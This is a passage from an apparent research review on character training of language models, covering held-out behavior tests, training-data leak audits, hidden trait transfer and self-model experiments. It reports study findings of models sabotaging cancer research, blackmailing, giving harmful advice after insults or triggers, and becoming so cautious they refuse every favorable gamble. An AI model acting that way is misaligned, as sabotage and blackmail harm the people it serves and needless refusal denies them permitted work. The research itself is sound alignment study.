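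A name can also affect actions. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, although the rate was still high with the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped. The similarity explanation predicts the same result, since a prompt containing the name Claude should be closer to the training data.

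They ran this test to diagnose the original Sonnet 4, so it doesn't measure the effect of training on reasons. It would be worth repeating on the models trained on plain refusals and those trained on refusals with reasons. If the reasons taught general norms, they should help about equally whatever the AI is called, but if they mostly changed what the model represents about Claude, they should help most when the AI is called Claude.

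Training on a large set of documents that included stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the baseline model skipped the document stage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of extra training. Training another model on as many documents about, say, an accounting program would show how much extra training alone changes the rate. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

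### Traits as statements and as procedures

A description of character can also be a statement ("I am cautious with money") or a procedure ("Whenever I spend money, I start by checking the risk"). Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared these two styles in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to have a moderate, specific dislike of risk, so that they would choose a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

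The researchers wrote 12 constitutions, six in each style, and the two sets otherwise varied in the same ways. A copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt served as the teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about risky decisions without seeing the constitution, and training moved its replies toward those to which the teacher assigned high probability. The researchers then gave the student choices between gambles, a format absent from training, and counted how often it picked the option that an agent with the intended attitude would pick. The table averages the results over the six constitutions in each style. The unrelated character looks after a small-town mineral collection.

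| Model | Untrained | Unrelated character | Procedures | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 21.6% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 22.2% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 19.3% | 57.1% | 80.1% |

Statements did better in all four models, and in 23 of the 24 pairs of constitutions that differed only in style. Dhoot and colleagues trained each version once, so any single pair could differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

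With the constitution in the prompt, the two styles scored within 2.4 points of each other in every model, between 84% and 88%. The statements' advantage therefore arose in training. Dhoot and colleagues explain it with the persona selection model. On their account, "I am risk-averse" is evidence about a character, while a procedure is a rule for one kind of situation.

A simpler explanation is that most of the training questions were not choices between gambles with the model's own money. One user, for instance, asked whether to leave a stable job for a raise. A procedure that begins "When I face a choice between gambles over my own resources" may hardly change the teacher's reply to that user, which would leave the student little to learn from it. The equal scores come from the gambling questions, where the procedures do apply. Comparing how strongly each style changed the teacher's replies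 to the training questions would test this explanation. The styles also overlap, because one of the supposed statements includes an instruction to write out a full calculation before choosing.

Gemma-4-31B, the model with the largest difference, may also have learned to be too cautious. On questions designed to detect excessive caution, it chose correctly 82% of the time before training, 74% after training on procedures and 67% after training on statements. In a further test of 64 items, the best student trained on statements turned down every favorable gamble, although its constitution describes it as "risk-averse, not timid". A model that had only learned to play safe would also get a high score in the table.

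Dhoot and colleagues also compared their students with models trained on worked answers to gambling questions. This doesn't cleanly test descriptions against demonstrations, because the two groups differed in their training questions, format and training method. The researchers also picked the best of 12 constitutions for each model, while each demonstration method had only one run. Only the comparison between the two styles is well matched.

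### The same rules with different motives

If reasons matter because they tell the model what kind of character it is, changing the reason behind a rule should change how the model generalizes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b by writing three constitutions that share five rules. The model must not cause harm, lie or cheat on evaluations, and it must favor America and prefer six particular cheeses. The first constitution gives no reasons for the rules. In the second, the model must follow them because its constitution assigns them. The third derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model avoids harm because the world has to trust American AI.

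The training was closely matched. Each model trained on 25 million tokens of documents and 5,104 question-and-answer pairs, then went through reinforcement learning in which another model graded its answers against the constitution. The arm without reasons had a slightly different mix of questions in reinforcement learning because it left out those about why the model behaves as it does.

The models learned their different motives. When asked why they preferred a cheese or a company, one cited its constitution and another cited benefits to America. But their behavior differed little. Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, and all three became about equally harmful. None did consistently better on tests of honesty and misalignment. A model's stated reason for following a rule may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will apply the rule.

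Khursheed and colleagues did only one run of character training per constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Their result also doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, because they changed the justification for a set of rules, while Kutasov and colleagues changed how the assistant reasoned about particular dilemmas. National loyalty is also an odd reason not to help someone build a weapon, and a model might generalize better from a reason that has more to do with the people who would get hurt.

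## Testing behaviors that never appeared in training

Comparing training arms is of little use if the training data already contain the behavior being tested. If one demonstration shows the assistant admitting that it lost a file, a model that later reports deleted records may just be repeating the demonstrated behavior. So the researcher has to choose a test behavior far enough from those in the data, then check that the data don't contain it.

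### Four kinds of held-out behavior

| What is new | Example for the candid assistant | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | After training on budgets, it admits an error in a travel plan | It learned a reply and gives it to similar prompts |
| Format | It admits an error in an email it sends as an agent | The same, if the formats look similar inside the network |
| An expected companion of the trait | It reports deleted records unasked | Pretraining already linked the two behaviors |
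| A behavior with an arbitrary link to the trait | It names files after rivers, because training documents describe a candid assistant that does | The documents linked the two behaviors |

A new topic is the weakest test. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured the same behavior on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship,

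$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models under many training settings. For sycophancy the two rates were nearly equal, so the new subjects were hardly new to the model. The line predicted the results of a model left out of the calculation well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

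The researcher should compare arms at equal rates on the trained topic. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. An arm that admits errors 80% of the time on budgets would admit them 50% of the time on travel plans, and an arm that reached 90% on budgets would reach 61% on travel plans. That 11-point gap would arise only because the second arm had learned the same thing more thoroughly. Every arm should also train the same layers of the network, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers.

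Traits that people would expect to accompany the trained ones are more interesting to test, but models learn which traits go together before any character training. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used about 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters to measure how strongly each of 385 trait scales was related to every other. They then measured the same relationships between the directions that represent those traits inside Qwen2.5-7B. The two sets of relationships had a correlation of 0.77. Training a model to be candid may therefore also strengthen other traits that people associate with candor. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues relies on such links.

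Intuition about which traits change together is unreliable, so it is safer to measure how traits are linked in the original model, for example by prompting it to be candid and recording what else changes. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) changed models' activations to strengthen one Big Five personality trait at a time. Other traits also changed, in patterns that departed from a standard model of human personality.

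To see why only an arbitrary link excludes what the model learned in pretraining, let *t* be the trained behavior, *b* the held-out one and *h* a persona the model can write as. Once training has shifted weight towards personas that show *t*, the probability of *b* is

$$P(b \mid t) = \sum_h P(b \mid h)\,P(h \mid t).$$

If personas that admit mistakes also tend to report lost records, P(b | t) is higher than P(b) even though the researcher has taught the model nothing about the connection. If b is instead naming files after rivers, P(b | t) should equal P(b) in the original model, so any link must come from the documents. In a stricter version, the researcher trains a second copy of the model on documents in which the candid assistant names its files after trees. If the same demonstrations of candor then lead one copy to use river names and the other to use tree names, pretraining can't explain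 the difference.

Berglund and colleagues used arbitrary facts of this kind for their fictitious chatbots. The chatbot Pangolin answered in German, though nothing about its name suggests German, and Aardvark answered the name of a country with its telephone code. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from different documents, and it partly succeeded. This differs from the case of the models that learned harmless answers matching Hitler's biography and then gave his name, because ordinary text already connects those facts to him.

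The training data have to state an arbitrary link somewhere, so they describe the behavior even if they never demonstrate it. Similarly, the stories in one *Story Imprinting* experiment conveyed a character's liking for activities such as spreadsheet work through narrated feelings and body language, never through dialogue. A companion behavior can be missing from the data altogether, but then pretraining may explain why the model shows it. Since no single behavior avoids both problems, a good experiment would include one of each kind, plus an arm trained on the documents alone.

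### Searching the training data for leaks

Suppose the held-out behavior is reporting deleted records without being asked. The researcher first defines what would count as a leak of this behavior into the training data. An assistant volunteering that it lost an attachment would count, and so would a story about a bookkeeper who confesses to losing a ledger. The search for leaks has to cover everything the model trains on, including system prompts, written-out reasoning and any web text in the mix.

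A keyword search for words like "deleted", "overwrote" and "restore" takes seconds and finds the obvious cases, but it misses any leak that uses none of the listed words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the trait to keep out of a list of names was lions. A search for "lion" finds Lionel, which made up 7.9% of the names, but misses Leo, which made up 6.0%. A judge model removed both.

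Next, the researcher looks for word sequences that the training data share with the test prompts or with replies that would count as success. Researchers commonly use 13-word sequences for long documents, and shorter ones suit short replies. This check catches copying but very little paraphrase. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that teach the solution to a test problem in different words. Checking for 13-word overlaps removed 6.09% of the confirmed duplicates for one programming benchmark and 0.10% for another. The best standard method removed about 6.5%, so data that pass these first two checks may still contain many leaks.

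The third step uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The researcher ranks the training examples by their similarity to each test item and reads the closest ones. Reading only the top match can miss duplicates. For the benchmark CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues found that the top match was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems, while the top 100 matches included one for 75.9%. High similarity doesn't prove a leak, since some pairs that scored above 0.8 weren't duplicates.

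Finally, a judge model checks the whole corpus against the written definition, one example at a time. Most character-training datasets are small enough for this. Judges catch clear cases more reliably than partial ones. Against 190 pairs labeled by hand, the judge in the Olmo study caught at least 96% of full duplicates but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that overlapped only in part. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A researcher can test their own audit by writing 50 disguised leaks, hiding them in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the audit finds.

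Even a few test items leaked into the training data may affect the result. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicated a test item, and training with duplicates at that rate raised accuracy on other questions from a reasoning benchmark by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between benchmarks, and nobody has measured it for character traits. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy, so the researcher doesn't need to delete everything on the same subject. The researcher should remove the flagged examples, retrain and check whether the result holds.

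### Traits that pass through clean text

Even a perfect search of the training data's content can miss a preference that a model will learn from it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes. They discarded every paraphrase that mentioned the animal or strayed from the original meaning. A second copy of the model, trained on the remaining paraphrases, chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The gain was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. In the same test with other animals, the gain was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls.

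Character training can have this problem because developers often have the model write its own training data with the full constitution in the prompt. If the constitution mentions the held-out behavior, it could influence the replies even when they never refer to that behavior, so the prompt used to write the demonstrations should omit it. The comparison with the uninstructed writer is also worth copying, since it shows how much of a change comes from the instructions given to the writer rather than from the sentences themselves.

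### Two behaviors joined only by documents

*Behavioral Couplings*, by Hahm and colleagues, comes closest to testing an arbitrary link in full. They invented three characters with two behaviors each. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about one character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that demonstrated only one of the character's behaviors. Finally, they counted how often the other behavior appeared in 100 replies, ten to each of ten questions.

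| Character | Demonstrated | Described but never demonstrated | Rate of the second behavior after demonstrating something similar instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Naming owls as its favorite animal | Naming the acacia as its favorite tree | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 0% (a teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) |

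The second behavior had a rate of zero after either stage alone and 23% to 93% after both, so the entire increase comes from the interaction between the stages. This pattern held across three different judge models.

However, when a behavior never appears after either stage alone, the stages can seem to interact more than they do. Suppose the odds of a behavior start at about 1 in 22,000 and each stage independently multiplies them by 148. Either stage alone would give a rate of 0.7%, so a sample of 100 replies could easily contain no cases, but both together would give 50%. That explanation is unlikely here, because the two single-stage arms produced no cases in 1,200 replies across two models and three characters, and a rate of 0.7% would have produced about eight. Smaller experiments should measure the probability of the held-out answer as well as whether it appears.

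For Acaciawl, the training documents may partly explain the low rates in the last column. The instructions for generating them included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model trained to prefer cats could have followed that rule. The other two characters had no such rule, and their rates were just as low. Quanquer's two behaviors are somewhat related, though, because the documents describe quantum research as its means of conquest.

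Hahm and colleagues then added a second set of documents that linked the undemonstrated behavior to a third one. These documents said, for instance, that people or systems that love acacias have the South Korean city of Gumi as their favorite. No document linked owls to Gumi, which a judge model verified by checking all 8,098. Demonstrating the love of owls still led the model to name Gumi in 100% of replies. Quanquer said it wanted a gigantic energy-collecting structure around the star Polaris in 71% of replies, and Ducky recommended whisky as a present for classmates in 64%.

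The error bars cover only repeated sampling from the same trained models. Another training run could give different rates, and ten questions per behavior is a small sample. These limits could cast doubt on the differences between characters, but hardly on the contrast between zero and 93%.

### A learned association or a self-model

Taken together, several of the follow-up experiments suggest that the models more likely learned that owl lovers love acacias than came to represent themselves as Acaciawl.

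One is the composition result, in which the added documents describe what is true of anyone who loves acacias or wants to conquer humanity, without naming the original characters. Learning only "I am Acaciawl" would therefore not lead a model to choose Gumi. The model also needed a rule about acacia lovers in general. It may have applied that rule to a view of itself as an acacia lover, but a chain of associations from owls to acacias to Gumi would be enough to produce that choice.

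The second stage of training turned out to be unnecessary. When a system prompt told the document-trained model that it loved owls, it named the acacia in 56% of replies on average. The rates were 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky, compared with zero for models that had not seen the documents. So the documents had already linked the behaviors, and any strong cue for the first could bring out the second. This is also consistent with a persona account, because a system prompt is evidence about who is speaking.

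Training in the opposite direction gave mixed results. Demonstrations of loving acacias brought out owls in 100% of replies, and demonstrations of wanting to conquer humanity brought out quantum mechanics in 97%, but demonstrations of discouraging friendships never brought out the rubber-duck voice. This failure may not count against the model having taken itself to be Ducky, because the training replies were in plain prose, which Ducky would not have used, so they were also evidence that the speaker was someone else. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the plain style competed with the duck's.

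None of the arms included questions about anyone except the model. An easy addition would be a prompt in which a user writes "I love owls" and asks the model to guess their favorite tree. If the model guesses the acacia for the user as readily as it names the acacia as its own favorite, it has learned an association that applies to everybody.

### From chat replies to agents' emails

Those tests used the same format as the demonstrations, short answers to questions. An experiment in May 2026 tested the trained traits in a different format. It used ten personas from *Open Character Training*, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving, in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' chat replies had to identify the persona behind each text. Its score was macro-F1, which combines the share of each persona's texts that the classifier finds with how often it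 is right when it names that persona. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.09.

The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies. The same models then worked as agents, with a long system prompt and tools, until they sent an email. The classifier scored 0.29 to 0.55 on the text of those emails. It scored close to chance on the original models' emails, so some of the character carried over.

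The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The classifier was trained to recognize sarcasm in chat replies and might miss it in emails. An assistant writing on a user's behalf also has good reason to keep its own personality out of the message. One could test the classifier by describing the persona in the agent's prompt and scoring the resulting emails. If even openly sarcastic emails scored 0.5, the low scores would mostly reflect the classifier's failure to detect sarcasm in emails.

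The test also changes two things at once, the email format and the agent setting. In a follow-up, the model drafted the email without the agent instructions, and most of the gap came from the agent setting and some from the email. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates such changes from the start by giving a model identical prompts and policies about transferring money, with and without access to working tools, so only the tools differ. For the candid assistant, the researcher could cross the two factors by asking for a chat reply and an email, each with and without tools.

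If the drop is real, it counts against the idea that training gave the model one character that it carries into every setting. The model could still have a self-model that is active mainly in chat, and Marks and colleagues allow for an Assistant that differs between contexts. The drop also wouldn't show that the model had learned only wording, since the emails still scored well above chance.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when a behavior will stay confined to the system prompt used in training. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviors, 15 system prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the network's activations from their state under the default prompt. Behaviors stayed more confined when the prompt moved the activations further, with average correlations of 0.72 in one base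 model and 0.59 in the other. On their account, all contexts share a default persona, and training spreads widely when it changes that persona. The similarity explanation also predicts that distance matters, so the correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance experimentally. They first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it does by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap between sycophancy under the playful prompt and under other prompts fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. But it also fell to between 11 and 14 points when the first stage matched the playful prompt to some other persona. Those versions also ended up closer to the default, though not as close, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the default persona and how much from the extra training.

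## Telling a self-model apart from general knowledge of a character

A model trained on the candid assistant's replies may report the deleted records because it has learned more about candid characters in general, or because it now represents the assistant as more candid. If the assistant A behaves as its type of character does, the probability that it shows a behavior b is

$$P(b \mid A) = \sum_k P(b \mid k)\,P(k \mid A),$$

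where k runs over types of character. General knowledge of characters is in P(b | k). The self-model is in P(k | A), the model's view of which type the assistant is. Training can raise the total through either factor, so a researcher needs controls that change one and leave the other alone.

The Corin arm does this by changing whose behavior appears in the data. A researcher can also vary how much the other character resembles the assistant, swap behaviors between characters, or change which character the model plays during the test.

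### Stories about human helpers

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) uses more of these controls than any other study. The researchers generated thousands of short stories in which one person asks another for help, and fine-tuned models to write them when a user requests a story. They then tested the assistant in ordinary chats.

Two experiments tested whether the assistant picks up more than phrases. In one, the training stories included a helper who gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which contained this sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Some of the 16% may come from giving in to an angry user, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed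 messages and an insult unrelated to the advice. In that test, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option close to 0% of the time, while one trained on 2,000 did so between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario.

In the other experiment, stories showed a helper's feelings about spreadsheets only through body language. Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets and 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

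### Swapping bees and crows

The main experiments put two kinds of character in competition by training Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about a helpful, polite character and half about a dismissive one. In half of each set, someone tells the character not to do something, and the character starts talking about an animal that serves as an arbitrary marker, bees for the helpful character and crows for the dismissive one.

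When a user told the trained assistant not to do something, it produced the helpful character's marker about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The gap was smaller (30% to 20%) when the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it.

These figures average over a second dataset in which the animals were the other way round. Suppose that each rate is the sum of an effect of the character, a, and an effect of the animal, e. With h for helpful and d for dismissive, the average difference is

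$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_h + e_{\text{bees}} - a_d - e_{\text{crows}}) + (a_h + e_{\text{crows}} - a_d - e_{\text{bees}})\big] = a_h - a_d.$$

So it doesn't matter whether bees are easier to learn than crows, or whether the original model already linked them to helpfulness. A valence shift can't explain the difference either, because neither animal is the nicer answer.

Swapping does not remove the other differences between the two sets of stories. A helpful character's lines are closer in tone and content to a chatbot's replies, so the model could pick up the marker from that similarity alone, without representing anything about who the assistant is.

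A further experiment dealt with much of this problem by changing only the name of the helper's university. The researchers wrote stories in which the name appeared on things like mugs and sweatshirts, and used either an elite university such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State. The two datasets were otherwise identical. When the user said they were confused, GPT-4.1 adopted the marker of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the marker of those from less prestigious ones in 21.7%.

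This is a very close match, but it is weaker evidence about resemblance than the helpfulness result. The researchers chose helpfulness in advance as a trait the assistant has, but they inferred that the assistant resembles elite graduates from the transfer itself, so the university result can't also show that resemblance causes transfer. The model may instead copy high-status people. The researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe, but they also report preliminary signs that social status matters.

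The elite marker won by 3 to 28 points in all six combinations of animals and writing style tested with GPT-4.1. In Kimi-K2.6 it won by 44.7% to 13.0%, but the gap shrank to 26.5% versus 23.3% with five times the learning rate and a larger batch. A researcher who gets the same result for two characters should therefore try other training settings before concluding that the difference between them doesn't matter.

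### Changing the character at test time

When system prompts made the same trained models dismissive or sarcastic, the models mostly talked about crows, the rival's marker, instead of bees. If the assistant had learned only that it talks about bees, a new persona should have weakened that habit without producing crows. The models had learned both habits and used whichever one suited the character they were playing.

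The resemblance can be superficial. In another set of stories, the rival was helpful but sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. A system prompt that asked for lists and French but explicitly ruled out sarcasm still made the rival's marker the more common one. The similarity explanation predicts this, since the prompt makes the conversation look more like the rival's stories. It seems implausible that ending its messages in French made the model take itself to be a different character.

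The effect also appears without an established assistant. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain text and then used sample dialogues to introduce either a helpful AI or an irritable man called Fred. The AI adopted the helpful character's marker, while Fred leaned toward the markers of the dismissive and sarcastic characters. Transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with pretraining-style text.

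The stories taught the model P(b | k), what each type of character does after the trigger. P(k | A) seems to have changed little, since the assistant mostly kept its usual manner and still called itself an AI. But P(k | A) determined which characters' habits the assistant picked up. In statistical terms, it was a moderator, a variable that changes the size of an effect. If character training works through the self-model, the self-model has to be a mediator, a variable that training changes and that in turn changes behavior.

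*Story Imprinting* presents its results as a possible conflict with the persona selection model, because stories about humans are not direct evidence about the assistant and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to belong to any persona from pretraining. The conflict is milder than it looks, because a persona account only has to assume that the assistant is a helpful character. Whatever the model learns about helpful characters then applies to the assistant.

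The same method could test whether character training changes P(k | A). After the candor training, the researcher would train the candid and neutral arms on identical stories in which candid people name files after rivers and evasive people name them after trees. A second dataset would swap the two habits. If the candid arm adopts the candid characters' habit more often than the neutral arm does, the candor training has probably moved the assistant closer to those characters. The trigger should come in the user's first message, because the model's own candid replies earlier in the chat could also make it resemble the candid characters. In the bees-and-crows experiment, the helpful character's marker was still the more common one when the trigger came in the first message, though both markers appeared less often.

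Changing only the assistant's name is a simpler test but, as with Claude Sonnet 4, the similarity explanation could also account for the result.

### Shuffled biographies

Another control keeps the facts about a character but no longer presents them as a single character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) used this control with 15 historical personas, including Darwin and Marie Curie. Each prompt contained 32 first-person questions and answers about one person's life, without naming them. The researchers then compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

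They scored each statement with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the network's activations. The measure is the change in score for the believed falsehoods minus the change for the rejected ones. A positive value means the biography shifted the scores toward the falsehoods that fit the person. In one control, the 32 facts came from the other 14 biographies, and in two others they were neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica.

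| Facts in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own biography | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Shuffled from the other 14 | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral, copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral, written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

According to the main text, the controls do not reproduce the effect. That is fair for Qwen, where only the matching biography gave a positive result. But in Llama, the shuffled biographies produced about three-quarters of the effect, and did so for all 15 personas. At most 0.21 of the total effect of 0.88 depended on using the right person's biography.

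The shuffled facts still all came from people of the past, though, and half of the test statements were general beliefs of the period. A model given facts about Tesla, Herodotus and Nixon together could reasonably infer that the speaker isn't modern. Shuffling facts about present-day people instead would show how much of the effect requires only a human biography.

All of this was done in the prompt, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning on a shuffled character would do. For the candid assistant, the equivalent arm would keep every self-description and demonstration but divide them among a dozen named assistants, each with some candid and some evasive habits. If the model still reported the deleted records as often as it does after training on the single candid assistant, a coherent candid character would not have been necessary for that behavior.

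Fine-tuning provides some evidence that coherence matters. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, the researchers replaced some of the replies written from one belief with either neutral replies or replies expressing a second belief. Specificity for the first belief fell by 6.2 points more with the second-belief replies than with the neutral ones. But the second-belief replies also teach that belief directly, which would lower specificity even if the model didn't rely on a consistent character.

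### Training the model in another role

A researcher can also have the model perform the behavior while playing another character, and then test the default assistant. Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) did this while developing their Persona Hierarchy Model. Some of their behavioral results are more informative for this question than the correlation they found with distance from the default persona.

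In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all under the same system prompt. They then asked the model unrelated questions under that prompt and under five others.

| Training prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A future date | 60.8% | 40.3% |
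| "You are a homunculus", an artificial being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The prompt that gave the model another identity confined the behavior best. This makes sense if bad advice from a homunculus is evidence about the homunculus and only weak evidence about the assistant. But the comparison included only one persona, so the unusual wording could also be the cause. A prompt that describes a homunculus without telling the model that it is one would be a good control.

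Zhao and colleagues also tried to protect the default persona during training. They taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and it did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers without a system prompt, the rates became 61.0% and 4.5%. The habit largely disappeared even under prompts for other characters, such as a noir detective, which the penalty didn't cover.

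Those characters seem to have been getting the habit from something they share with the default assistant. A self-model account requires something like this, a central character that training can change or leave alone. But the penalty also trains the model in how to behave without the training prompt, so the model may have learned to treat that prompt as a trigger. Applying the same penalty under the detective's prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If the default assistant matters most, the penalty should do less to limit the goblin habit to the training prompt when it is applied to the detective instead.

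Earlier training can make a behavior less confined to the prompt it was trained under. After learning to mention goblins with no system prompt, the model learned sycophancy under three other prompts. Sycophancy was then 7.4 points higher under the training prompt than under the rest, compared with 20.7 points higher without the goblin training. A researcher who uses another role as a control should therefore start every arm from the same checkpoint.

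### Whether resemblance is enough

Researchers could agree on all these results and still disagree about whether they involve a self-model. On one view, a language model's self-model is just its representation of the assistant character, and a trait is part of the self to the extent that characters like the assistant have it. On the other view, a model has a self-model only if it processes information about itself differently from the same information about anyone else.

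*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes close to the resemblance view. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarize news articles as 22 different characters, then asked the default assistant whether it had written each summary. It said yes with probability 0.89 for the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, and 0.05 for the pirate's. The further a character was from the assistant inside the network, the less often the assistant claimed that character's text (a correlation of −0.88). G. concludes that if the model has a self, it is the assistant character. A preliminary result from *Story Imprinting* also supports the resemblance view, because stories about AIs did not transfer to the assistant significantly more than stories about humans.

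Someone who holds the first-person view would call the librarian result a mistake by the model, because something that represents itself should be able to tell its own sentences from those of something that resembles it. Hao and Ho's definition of a self-conception in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* does not include resemblance to the assistant.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a possible basis for such a representation. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own messages from other text, and the model's predictions followed this distinction. A model would need something like this to learn more from its own conduct than from Corin's, though distinguishing its own messages is far from representing itself as candid.

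First-person grammar alone should not satisfy either side. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found 765 passages from base models in the Pythia family in which an AI described itself in the first person. In 74% of them, the model was continuing a story about a chatbot. The paper's objection is that a novelist who switches from the third person to the first changes the narrative position but does not become the character.

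*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that asking a model about itself, rather than about a generic agent, mainly made its answers more favorable and added little that was specific to the model. Because candor is admirable, a model may be more likely to say that it would report the loss than that Corin would, regardless of its training. A difference between the two answers should therefore count as evidence of a self-model only if training on self-attributed material increases it, as with the contrast of 2.3 to 3.8 points between judgments of the self and of Sam.

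| Result | Resemblance view | First-person view |
|---|---|---|
| Traits transfer more from characters like the assistant | Evidence of a self-model | General knowledge of characters is enough |
| A persona prompt reverses which traits appear | The prompt changed the self-model | The model knows what several characters do |
| The same material has more effect when it is about the model | Attribution is another form of resemblance | Evidence of a self-model |
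| Attribution makes no difference once format and resemblance match | Expected | Evidence against a self-model |

The third row shows a weakness in the resemblance view. If being labeled "you" counts as resembling the assistant, no attribution effect could ever count against it. Its defenders can avoid this by measuring resemblance before training, for example from judges' ratings of how each character behaves with the labels removed. The researcher would then train on several characters, some like the assistant and some not, and attribute each one's behavior to the model in one arm and to someone else in another. With R for the rated resemblance and S equal to 1 in the self-attributed arms, a simple model of the held-out behavior is

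$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 S.$$

A positive β₁ is compatible with both views. The resemblance view predicts that β₂ is close to zero, while the first-person view requires it to be clearly positive in matched formats. So far, changing the character has shifted results by up to about 40 points, and changing the attribution has usually shifted them by only a few points. These figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that a trained assistant's new behavior comes more from what the model knows about characters like the assistant than from anything it has learned about itself specifically.

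## Measuring the outcome and calculating the effect

A researcher can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, or find one that isn't there, by measuring the wrong outcome, comparing unequally trained arms or training each arm only once.

### Self-report as a check on training

The simplest test of the candid assistant is to ask whether it would report records it had deleted. If it answers no, the training probably didn't take hold, and there is little point in running more demanding tests. A yes shows that the model can describe the trained character, which is close to what the identity statements taught it to do, but it doesn't show what the model would do after deleting records.

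Risk-taking is an example of how a model's self-reports and behavior can differ. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs. They added each direction at the same strength while the model answered questionnaires and while it played two gambling games, and counted a change only if it far exceeded what random directions produced.

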